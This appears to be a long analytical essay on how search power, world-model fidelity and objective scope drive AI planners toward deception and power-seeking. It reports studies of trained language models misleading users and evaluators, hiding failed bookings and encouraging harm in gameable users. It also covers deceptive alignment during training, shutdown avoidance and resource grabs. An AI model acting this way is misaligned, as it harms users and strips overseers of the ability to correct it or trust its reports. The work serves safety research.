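Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a chess program with deep search as a consequentialist over a narrow domain. Commenters under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* contrasted such programs with a planner that has the same goal and a model of the rest of the world.

A chess planner's world model can expand while its only aim, a final position in which the grandmaster has lost, stays fixed. If the model contains only the board, the planner predicts that asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid will have no effect, because the question moves no piece. The planner therefore scores the question the same as saying nothing.

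If the world model also covers how the grandmaster plays chess, the planner can choose moves that exploit his habits. In an extreme example from the thread, God writes a book to help a beginner beat the champion Magnus Carlsen. One commenter pointed out that half a page would be enough, because God could predict each of Carlsen's replies and write down a single list of moves to play in order. The beginner could then win within the rules of chess without any skill or search.

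Once the world model includes the grandmaster's secret affair, asking him about Madrid becomes a very strong move. The planner has to predict that he will understand the hint, be afraid, and therefore lose as gracefully as he can. It also helps to predict that the arbiter would stop the match after an open threat but would see nothing wrong with a question about a trip.

A planner that understands its own place in the world has even more options. The system's imagined advice was to mention Madrid and then ask it for another plan, which makes sense only if it expects people to consult it again. Another commenter suggested that a powerful enough system might gather computing power to rule out mistakes, or protect its servers so that nobody could turn it off.

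The objective stayed the same throughout. An objective that depends only on the final position still rewards blackmail, because blackmail uses the man's private life to change what happens on the board. The set of possible actions matters too. One commenter thought chess was safe because people can easily check that an output is a chess move. That check rules out the question about Madrid, however well the planner knows the man.

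Another commenter attributed the danger to a gap between the world model and the objective. People can state exactly what they want on a chessboard, but in a world that includes the grandmaster's health and marriage, any short description of winning leaves out most of what they care about. The commenter concluded that a specialised system is safe only if its environment is small enough for people to state the goal completely and the system can't infer that a larger environment exists. The commenter admitted to being almost certainly overconfident, and the second condition does look stricter than necessary, because a system might know that people exist and still predict them too poorly to blackmail anyone.

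### Why accurate prediction can also prevent harm

The world model only returns predictions, and the objective ranks them. If the model predicts that asking about Madrid will frighten the grandmaster, a planner whose objective covers only the result has a reason to ask, while one whose objective counts his distress would avoid the subject. A planner with no information about him might ask about Madrid as a polite question and frighten him by accident.

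Plan E is a clearer example. It contains no false statements, so a penalty on them wouldn't rule it out. To reject the plan because it misleads customers, the system has to predict what they will conclude, and its objective has to count their mistake against the plan. A system that can't predict readers' conclusions will also mislead people when it has nothing to gain. For example, a system that writes medicine instructions has to foresee how a tired patient might misread them.

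A good world model may also make a good objective easier to specify. Carlsmith thinks a sophisticated world model will already represent concepts such as what humans would approve of, so a goal that refers to one of them would take few extra parameters. For a concept like honesty, he roughly estimates at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter network. By the same reasoning, training could just as easily produce a system that seeks approval, honestly or not.

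Developers probably can't rely on a system not knowing how to gain power. Carlsmith accepts that an aligned system might never consider seizing power, but he expects effective planners that are smarter than humans to understand by default how they could get power and what they could do with it. He also thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of his prerequisites for seeking power in unintended ways, although he considers the question of incentives much less clear.

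### Learning whom to mislead

In two experiments from 2024, language models received information about people's reactions during training. Like the network rewarded for renewals in the earlier example, these models had no separate world model, so the results are evidence about what a network learns about people, not how well it plans.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, to please simulated users. The users wanted help with personal problems, bookings, risky decisions or political questions. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones.

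Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged substance abuse, violence and theft in users who wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. The same kind of training had similar effects on Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs every user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and added background notes hinting that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to everyone else.

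A short calculation shows why information about individuals matters so much. Let g be the probability that a user will reward a harmful reply, G the gain if they do and H the loss if they don't. The harmful reply pays when

gG > (1 − g)H

Suppose a harmful reply gains the system G if the user is gameable and loses it H otherwise. If 2% of users are gameable and the system can't tell them apart from the rest, it gains on average from harmful replies only if G is more than 49 times H. Now suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of gameable users show some trait and only 5% of other users do. A user with the trait has about a 27% chance of being gameable, so G need only be more than about 2.7 times H. The system can then gain from harmful replies to users with the trait, but not to others. Without this information, it would probably have behaved well towards everyone.

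The trait that distinguishes the two groups of users needn't be related to gullibility. In one version of the experiment, the groups differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned that users who liked red would reward harmful replies and users who liked blue would not. It learned this faster than it had learned from the notes about gullibility, perhaps because mentioning gullibility makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

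Williams and colleagues then added a second model, GPT-4o-mini, as an overseer to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the overseer could see failed tool calls and had instructions to treat hiding such errors as deception. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The renewal system's switch from plan C to plan E follows the same pattern.

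Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. These tests probably don't include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

All the users were simulated, and the booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues present the results as showing that such behaviour can emerge, and do not estimate how often it would. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training.

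### Learning what evaluators miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge the output of two 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

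For the questions, the training reward came from a model trained to predict human judgements from either the same task or ChatbotArena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, the researchers observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

This crude rule predicted the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as another person could. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people. Whether the program was actually correct predicted the verdicts less well, at 0.49.

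After training, people approved of the models' work more often, but the work was barely more correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements from the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, judgements from ChatbotArena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
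| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model wrote tangled code with few separate functions, so they had to rely on their own tests, which the code passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's passed 58% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less.

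When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the misleading answers came from a reward that missed the same errors the evaluators missed.

The programming result fits the definition of deception only loosely. The reward depended only on passed tests, so the model didn't need any picture of the person who would read the code, and the evaluators' false beliefs were a by-product. The third object of prediction, what overseers will notice, may therefore be easier to learn than it sounds, because a system can learn what its overseers check without modelling them as people.

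Evaluators have one advantage over users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the particular person who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

### How well current systems move people

The models in both experiments were small even by 2024 standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. The researchers compared these shifts with those after a non-political chat.

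Members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI systems still outperformed the coached debaters by about 4 points and the public by about 8. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

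The AI systems' lead over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

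Persuasion is therefore an indirect measure of how well these systems predict people. When they wrote at the same speed as skilled humans, they were no more persuasive, so there is little sign that they understood their listeners better. Researchers had also done part of the predicting for them by telling them to use a strategy that earlier work had found most effective. A system can apparently be more persuasive than experts without having a better model of people, if it writes much faster.

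A system's model of people may improve with experience. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives the example of a health assistant that adjusts its messages using everything it has learned from other patients, and it may have met more patients than any doctor has. The paper also notes that an AI system can generate several replies and choose the one it predicts will be most persuasive (best-of-n), like a politician with a team of speechwriters.

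The most worrying finding for deception is that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A system that correctly predicted these listeners' reactions would therefore expect them to penalize falsehoods very little, so any substantial penalty would have to come from its overseers or its own objective.

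The effect also extended to donations in the fourth study, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

These participants had volunteered for online surveys and chatted by text with strangers for a median of 10 to 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people tested, and that reaching an audience at all may matter more than persuading it well.

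Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion produced by the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The gain in donations was gone after about four and a half months. The fading would matter little to a system with a weekly objective, because the customers would already have renewed.

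## How much of the future the objective depends on

A weekly deadline is one way to limit what an objective depends on, and each kind of limit affects the system's choice of plans differently.

### The dimensions of scope

Designers can limit which outcomes an objective counts, how far into the future it extends, and how much of the world it covers. They can also cap the score. In the renewal example, the company could count renewals alone or include refunds and complaints. It could stop counting on Friday or continue for five years, and it could count only this week's customers or everyone who might ever subscribe.

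It could also cap the score. The false deadline (plan C) brings 460 renewals in a week, and the honest plan B brings 340. If the cap is 340 renewals, the two plans tie and the system gains nothing by lying. If the cap is 400, plan C still scores higher.

A ceiling is less effective when the system is unsure of the outcome. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) repeat Yudkowsky's argument that an agent almost certain it has reached its goal may still make ever larger plans to become more certain. Suppose 340 renewals are worth one point and anything less is worth nothing. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 points to the expected score, and a system with no other considerations would go to great lengths to gain them. The designers would have to cap the expected score as well, for example by treating any plan with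 a 99% chance of success as good enough.

### Scope and coverage

Five-year revenue has wide scope but poor coverage of what people care about. A hospital robot's objective has narrow scope but good coverage if it depends on everything that matters to one patient for the next hour.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives conditions under which a system that keeps optimizing an incomplete objective makes people arbitrarily badly off. In an invented example, a company's system divides 100 units of effort between answering customers quickly (x) and protecting their data (y), so x + y = 100. Customers' satisfaction is log x + log y, but the objective counts only x. As the system moves x toward 100, y approaches 0 and satisfaction falls without limit.

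Suppose the system starts with x = 20 and y = 80, which gives a satisfaction of 7.4. Shifting effort towards speed at first raises satisfaction, which peaks at 7.8 when the two are equal. Satisfaction then falls to 6.8 when y is 10, 4.6 when y is 1 and about zero when y is 0.01, and it keeps falling without limit as y approaches zero. The system's score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues measured a similar curve with their reward models.

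The damage in this example depends on the assumptions that speed and data protection compete for the same effort and that customers' losses have no limit. If protecting data took no effort, a system that ignored data protection would have no reason to cut it.

Ngo and colleagues apply the result to a system that has learned to value both honesty and making money. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide search for ways to make money will probably find some that are honest by its concept but not by ours.

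In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that advanced systems would have such crude objectives. He discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to speed up the drug trials. When Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that we can't assume a far more capable system would take its instructions so literally. Ngo and colleagues' reply to this kind of argument is that a system may understand what its designers want without adopting it as a goal, because training selects goals for the reward they bring. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is good evidence of understanding but weak evidence of what a planner would do.

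### Why a narrow area can still mean wide effects

A model that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015 suggests that a system whose objective covers only one place can still have reason to take resources from other places. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a score for the state of each. The agent strips a region it is indifferent to whenever it gains more resources than it spends and can use the surplus elsewhere. It also strips a region it cares about when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region.

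They illustrate this with regions made of bits. The agent can destroy a 1 in any region to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere else. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region, so moving a 1 from a region with weight 1 to a region with weight 5 raises the score by 4.

Thorstad objects that the designers choose the weights. If they gave the region where people live the largest weight, resources would flow into it. That addresses the concern about area but not the one about coverage, since the agent would fill people's region with 1s whether or not they wanted them. He also points out that designers could bound the agent's utility or make it avoid acts that people would probably judge catastrophic.

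A system whose objective covers only a narrow area can still affect things outside that area. Whether it takes resources from outside depends on whether more resources would raise its score, which depends largely on the score's ceiling and the objective's time horizon.

### When acquiring resources pays

Suppose a system makes one unit of progress a day and its score is the total progress by day T, its horizon. It could instead spend the first c days acquiring resources, such as computing power, that multiply its daily progress by g. Working directly brings T units, while preparing first brings g(T − c). Preparation pays when

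g(T − c) > T, which means T > gc/(g − 1)

With c = 10 and g = 3, the break-even horizon is 15 days.

| Horizon (days) | Progress without preparing | Progress after preparing for 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 365 | 365 | 1,065 |

An objective's time horizon rules out only acquisitions that are slow compared with it. If a software agent can triple its speed by spending one minute taking over an idle server, then after a minute and a half it has done as much work as it would have done without the server, and it is ahead from then on. Carlsmith suggests that a ten-minute deadline may be too short for stolen computing power to be useful, but it would be long enough in this case.

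The risk of being caught lengthens the break-even horizon. If overseers catch the system with probability d while it is preparing, and it makes no progress once caught, we replace g with (1 − d)g. In the example, a 50% chance of being caught doubles the break-even horizon to 30 days, and if d is two-thirds or more, preparation is not worthwhile at any horizon.

A system's objective may have no deadline but give less weight to later progress. If each day's progress counts γ times as much as the previous day's, with γ between 0 and 1, preparation is worthwhile when gγᶜ > 1. With the same c and g, γ must be above about 0.896.

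Preparation can be worthwhile even for a task with a definite end, if the system's objective is to finish as soon as possible. Suppose c days of preparation make the system g times as fast. A job that needs W days of direct work then takes c + W/g days, so preparing is quicker when W > gc/(g − 1). This is the same threshold as before, applied to the size of the job.

Resources are also useful as insurance. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) compares two people travelling to the airport by bus, one of whom has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down. Someone making a sandwich from ingredients already in the kitchen needs no such reserve, because they can plan every step. More can go wrong during a long task, so a reserve is more useful.

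### How the horizon affects deception

A short horizon can make lying more attractive, because the system is scored before anyone discovers the lie. Suppose plan C, which includes a lie, brings 120 more renewals than plan B, but customers discover the lie on day 21 and the company then loses 300 renewals. The lie gains 120 renewals over a horizon shorter than 21 days and loses a net 180 over a longer one.

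A longer horizon deters only some lies if customers may not discover them. If they discover a lie with probability q, lying loses an average of 300q renewals, so it still produces a net gain when q is below 40%.

Shortening the horizon to prevent resource acquisition can therefore encourage deception. In the earlier example, horizons longer than 15 days reward acquiring resources, and horizons that end before customers discover the lie reward lying. If customers discover it on day 21, every horizon rewards at least one of these behaviors, and horizons between 15 and 21 days reward both. If they discover it on day 8, horizons between 8 and 15 days reward neither. Horizons that reward neither exist only when people discover lies before acquiring resources becomes worthwhile, so faster checking widens their range.

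Short horizons can cause other harm. Ngo and colleagues mention an agent trained to harvest trees that cut down all of them before learning to leave some standing so the forest could regrow.

Some deception requires long-term planning. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that has learned a different goal from the one its trainers reward, and that knows it is in training. If it plans only for the short term, it acts on its own goal, and training corrects it. If it plans for the long term, it behaves as the trainers want until training ends, which keeps its goal intact, and then pursues that goal. This second behavior is called *deceptive alignment*.

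Whether a system gains by hiding its goal during training depends on how far into the future its objective extends. Suppose training will last another 100 steps. A system that acts openly on its own goal earns one point per step by its own standards, but training corrects it after 10 steps, leaving it with 10 points. A system that hides its goal earns nothing for 100 steps and one point per step afterwards. Hiding is better only if the system's objective covers more than 110 steps. Partly for this reason, researchers have proposed training systems to pursue only immediate results.

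Ngo and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about future systems. It requires a system to have a goal that lasts beyond training and to be able to tell when training has ended. They found that GPT-4 could tell whether news articles were too recent to have been in its training data, but detecting the end of training is harder.

### The power-seeking theorem

The break-even formula assumes that the acquired resources help with the goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to establish the more general claim that most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open.

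They use Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent adds up its future rewards, multiplying each one by a discount rate γ for every step of delay, and an optimal policy maximizes this total.

In the paper's main example, an agent at a junction can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. It can't return to the junction. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay indefinitely. The left-hand room has one such place, and another that the agent must leave as soon as it arrives.

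Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total reward available from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor at the front converts the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one such number. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

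The proof relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes the left-hand room better than the right, swapping the rewards of the left-hand places with those of matching places on the right makes the right-hand room better, because it offers everything the left-hand room does and more. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, of all the ways to distribute the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour the right as the left.

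This result holds at every discount rate, but real environments rarely have the exact symmetry it needs. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for γ = 1, where only the average reward over an endless future matters. Then, optimal agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. Shutdown is one such state because an agent can't leave it, so most reward functions give the agent reason to avoid shutdown altogether.

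In the example, the discount rate γ affects how often shutdown is optimal. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so if the rewards are independent random numbers, shutting down is the best of the three moves for a third of reward functions. When γ = 1, shutdown competes with the three other places where the agent could stay forever. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that avoiding shutdown is then optimal for at least three-quarters of the ways to distribute the rewards. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, which has far more states, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

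Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power, in their sense, takes power away from other agents. Their results assume optimal behaviour and an agent that can see the full state of its environment, although they expect the main conclusions to apply more widely.

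### Objections to the theorem

Thorstad separates three often conflated claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that Turner's theorem doesn't establish the third claim, which the case for catastrophe needs. An agent has power in Turner's sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving whales.

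Thorstad also replaces the example's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same. But then we can't predict what the agent will do by counting states, as the argument about shutdown does.

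His third objection concerns the rearranged rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. Many rearrangements of those numbers would make it prefer one of the rooms, but the agent doesn't have those other preferences.

I think this objection rules out using the theorem to predict what a particular system will do. The theorem is more useful when designers know little about what goal training has produced, because it shows how many possible goals would lead to trouble. Even then, counting goals equally is questionable. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to choose good ones.

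The theorem also implies little about narrow objectives. When every state has its own random reward, almost any change to the agent's future changes its score. An objective that depends only on the accuracy of one message would be very unusual among such random rewards, but designers could choose it deliberately.

Levinstein and Rushing argue that "power" has several meanings. Turner's definition concerns how useful a position is to an agent whose goal we don't know. The power that threatens people is control over resources that matter to them, such as money, oxygen or other people's decisions. The power a capable agent has reason to seek is robustness, meaning a position from which it can still reach its own goal if circumstances change.

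Robustness doesn't always require control. Being president of the United States would help with many goals but interfere with playing professional baseball. A system that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible might do better to support a healthy economy that keeps producing and improving chips than to seize chip factories. Levinstein and Rushing expect a system to seek control of resources only if its particular goal requires it. They still estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, for example because it sees people as a danger to its survival or needs the same raw materials.

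### Whether goals learned in small settings grow

The goal a system learns can have a wider scope than the objective its designers chose. Ngo and colleagues call a goal *broadly scoped* if it applies in a wide range of contexts, including over longer periods, across larger areas and at more extreme degrees of success than the system encountered in training. They give several reasons to expect such goals.

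A model's objective may extend further into the future than the tasks it was trained on. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A more advanced model might similarly extend "follow instructions" to tasks that take much longer than any in its training. "Follow instructions" may also be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", and training tends to favour simple goals. Human goals have broadened in a similar way. Humans evolved to seek the approval of those around them, but many now seek it from millions of strangers or from future generations. Developers may also train systems directly on broad, ambitious tasks such as running a company.

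The InstructGPT example shows a habit extending to a new language, which is different from a goal extending to a longer horizon. Thorstad thinks training on a wider range of situations makes goals less likely to generalize badly. His point is stronger for errors that appear in training than for long-term ambitions, which a system may have no chance to act on during training.

A reader of Ngo's 2020 essay asked him about a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system has the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computer hardware to do it. Ngo replied that the example leaves out what it means to "give" a system a goal. Suppose training rewards a system for solving maths problems, but the system can only think, with no chance to acquire resources. It might learn the goal of solving problems by any means, which Ngo would call large-scale, or the goal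 of solving them by thinking, which he wouldn't. He was unsure which it would learn, though he thought the second more natural for this kind of task.

Besides the ten coffees, he gave the example of putting a cup on a table. If that turned out to require world peace, he would give up rather than start working for it, because people notice when a goal no longer fits its usual context.

The objective "Prove this theorem" can be small in some dimensions and large in others. It counts a single outcome, and the score stops rising once the proof exists. But it has no deadline, and if the proof needs a lot of computation, a system that aims to finish soon has a reason to acquire computers first. Adding "by thinking" restricts the means rather than the outcome, so it works like the penalty c(a) that represents an inhibition. A system that has learned only the goal of getting the proof lacks this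 restriction, even if it never violated it in training.

### Experiments that vary the goal

Ngo and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers changed a model's training objective and looked for power-seeking. In one, from 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues had language models play text-based games about social situations, and the models fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. This supports the idea that models seek more power when they focus more on a score, at least in games where power helps to win.

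In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models, and models trained with more reinforcement learning, more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. The study measured the models' answers to questions about themselves, not their actions.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the horizon. Making a model larger changes its knowledge as well as its apparent goals, and training it to win a game changes the kinds of plan it generates. A direct test would be to give one model the same task and tools with different deadlines, and record at which deadlines it tries to obtain more computing power. If the model plans as the simple formula assumes, those attempts should become common once the deadline exceeds gc/(g − 1).

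## What the three quantities do together

Developers rarely change only one of the three quantities. A larger model usually predicts people better and can handle longer tasks, and a bigger computing budget lets it consider more plans. A simple model of the renewal system, with invented numbers, shows how the effects combine.

### A model of the renewal system

Suppose the scores of honest messages follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a typical honest message brings 300 renewals and the standard deviation is 40, the plain reminder scores 0 and plan B scores 1. One message in 1,000 is deceptive. Deceptive messages vary just as much as honest ones, but their average score is higher by a predicted advantage, A:

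A = 3 × fidelity × scope

Fidelity and scope each run from 0 to 1. Here, fidelity is the share of the customers' reaction to a false deadline that the world model predicts, and scope is the share of that reaction that the objective counts. If both are 1, a typical deceptive message brings 420 renewals, and the false deadline (plan C) brings 460 and scores 4.

The system draws n messages and sends the one with the highest score. The table compares the expected scores of the best honest message and the best deceptive one. The last column gives the chance that the system sends a deceptive message.

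| Candidates (n) | Advantage (A) | Best honest score | Best deceptive score | Chance of sending a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 (full fidelity and scope) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 (half fidelity, full scope) | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 21% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 70% |

Halving the scope has the same effect as halving the fidelity, because the formula multiplies them. If either is zero, A is zero and deceptive messages score no better than honest ones. The system then sends a deceptive message one time in 1,000, no matter how long it searches.

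Honest messages start with an advantage in numbers. Among 100,000 candidates, about 99,900 are honest and 100 are deceptive, and the best of 99,900 draws usually beats the best of 100. A deceptive message usually wins only if A is larger than this gap. The best of m draws from a standard normal distribution scores roughly √(2 ln m), so with p as the deceptive share the gap is

√(2 ln n) − √(2 ln np) = 2 ln(1/p) / (√(2 ln n) + √(2 ln np))

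When n is large, the two square roots on the right are almost equal, and the gap is about ln(1/p)/√(2 ln n). It shrinks as n grows, but very slowly. Between 100,000 and 100 million candidates it falls only from 1.9 to 1.3. (The approximation gives 1.4 and 1.1, so it is somewhat too low at these sizes.)

The number of candidates at which the two kinds of message draw level therefore rises steeply as A falls. It is between 1,000 and 2,000 when A is 3, about 5 million when A is 1.5, and about three trillion when A is 1. When A is 0.5, it is more than 10⁴⁰, which is more than any system could sample.

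### What the model leaves out

The gap slowly closes because the normal distribution has thin tails. If each further standard deviation made a score only about 2.7 times rarer, as in an exponential distribution, the gap would stay at ln(1/p), or 6.9, for every n. The system would then send a deceptive message about 2% of the time when A is 3, however long it searched. Nobody knows how scores are distributed for real plans.

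The model also assumes independent draws, but a search that varies its best candidate so far could find deceptive messages much sooner. It also leaves out any penalty on lying, which would in effect be subtracted from A.

The formula applies only when nobody checks and the objective ends before customers discover the lie. Otherwise, more fidelity or more scope can lower A, as in the earlier examples of the compliance officer and the later cancellations.

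Finally, low fidelity in the model only makes the advantage of lying look smaller. An actual world model with low fidelity also makes errors, and a search favours plans whose outcomes the world model overestimates.

### Which quantity is responsible

Suppose a company raises the system's fidelity from 0.5 to 1 and n from 1,000 to 100,000. The chance of a deceptive message rises from 5% to 99%. How much of that increase comes from the longer search?

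If the company extends the search first, the chance rises from 5% to 21%, and better prediction then raises it to 99%. If the company improves prediction first, the chance rises from 5% to 33%, and the longer search then raises it to 99%. Search's share of the total increase therefore depends on the order. It is a sixth if search comes first and 70% if it comes second.

The chance of deception depends on search power, fidelity and scope together, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others. At n = 100,000 and half fidelity, doubling the fidelity raises the chance of deception more than multiplying n by a thousand does. When fidelity is already full and n is 1,000, only more search or a different proposal distribution can raise it. If scope is zero, neither search nor fidelity has any effect.

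How the three quantities combine may explain some of the disagreement about where the danger lies. A chess program has enormous search power but almost no information about people, so its search looks harmless. Researchers who imagine a system that already understands people and has goals that extend to the whole world will see more search as the step that makes it dangerous.

### The optimizer's curse

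A search that relies on imperfect predictions tends to choose plans that turn out worse than predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the recommended option is likely to be one they overestimated.

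Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With four options the expected disappointment is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The option the analysts chose has a true value no higher than that of the truly best option, and an estimate no lower. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. That difference averages zero for the best option, so it can't average less than zero for the chosen one.

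The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than first reported. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the analysts pick the best option 73% of the time. With values of −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the original paper's disappointment figures, 0.22 and 0.05, to an error in its simulation.

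Errors in a world model affect which plan a system chooses only when they differ between plans. If a system that chooses renewal messages overestimates how many customers want to stay, it overestimates the success of every message equally, so the error doesn't change which one it sends.

Those errors may be larger for unusual plans, because the world model has less experience of them. Suppose, as another invented example, that true scores have the same distribution for every kind of message. The system predicts familiar messages exactly, but its errors on one unfamiliar kind increase the spread of their predicted scores from 1 to 1.5. If that kind makes up 1 in 1,000 of 100 million candidates, its best predicted score is about 6.6, against 5.7 for the best familiar message. The system therefore usually sends the unfamiliar message, whose true score is about 2.9. The search favours unfamiliar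 messages even though neither the objective nor the predictions favour them on average.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. For the unfamiliar messages, that means multiplying each predicted score by 1/2.25, the share of the variation that is real. The best one then scores 2.9 and loses. Ben-Haim objects that this method requires probability distributions for the true values and the errors, and asks where anyone would get them. For a planner, they are hardest to get for the strangest plans.

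### Plans that exploit the world model's mistakes

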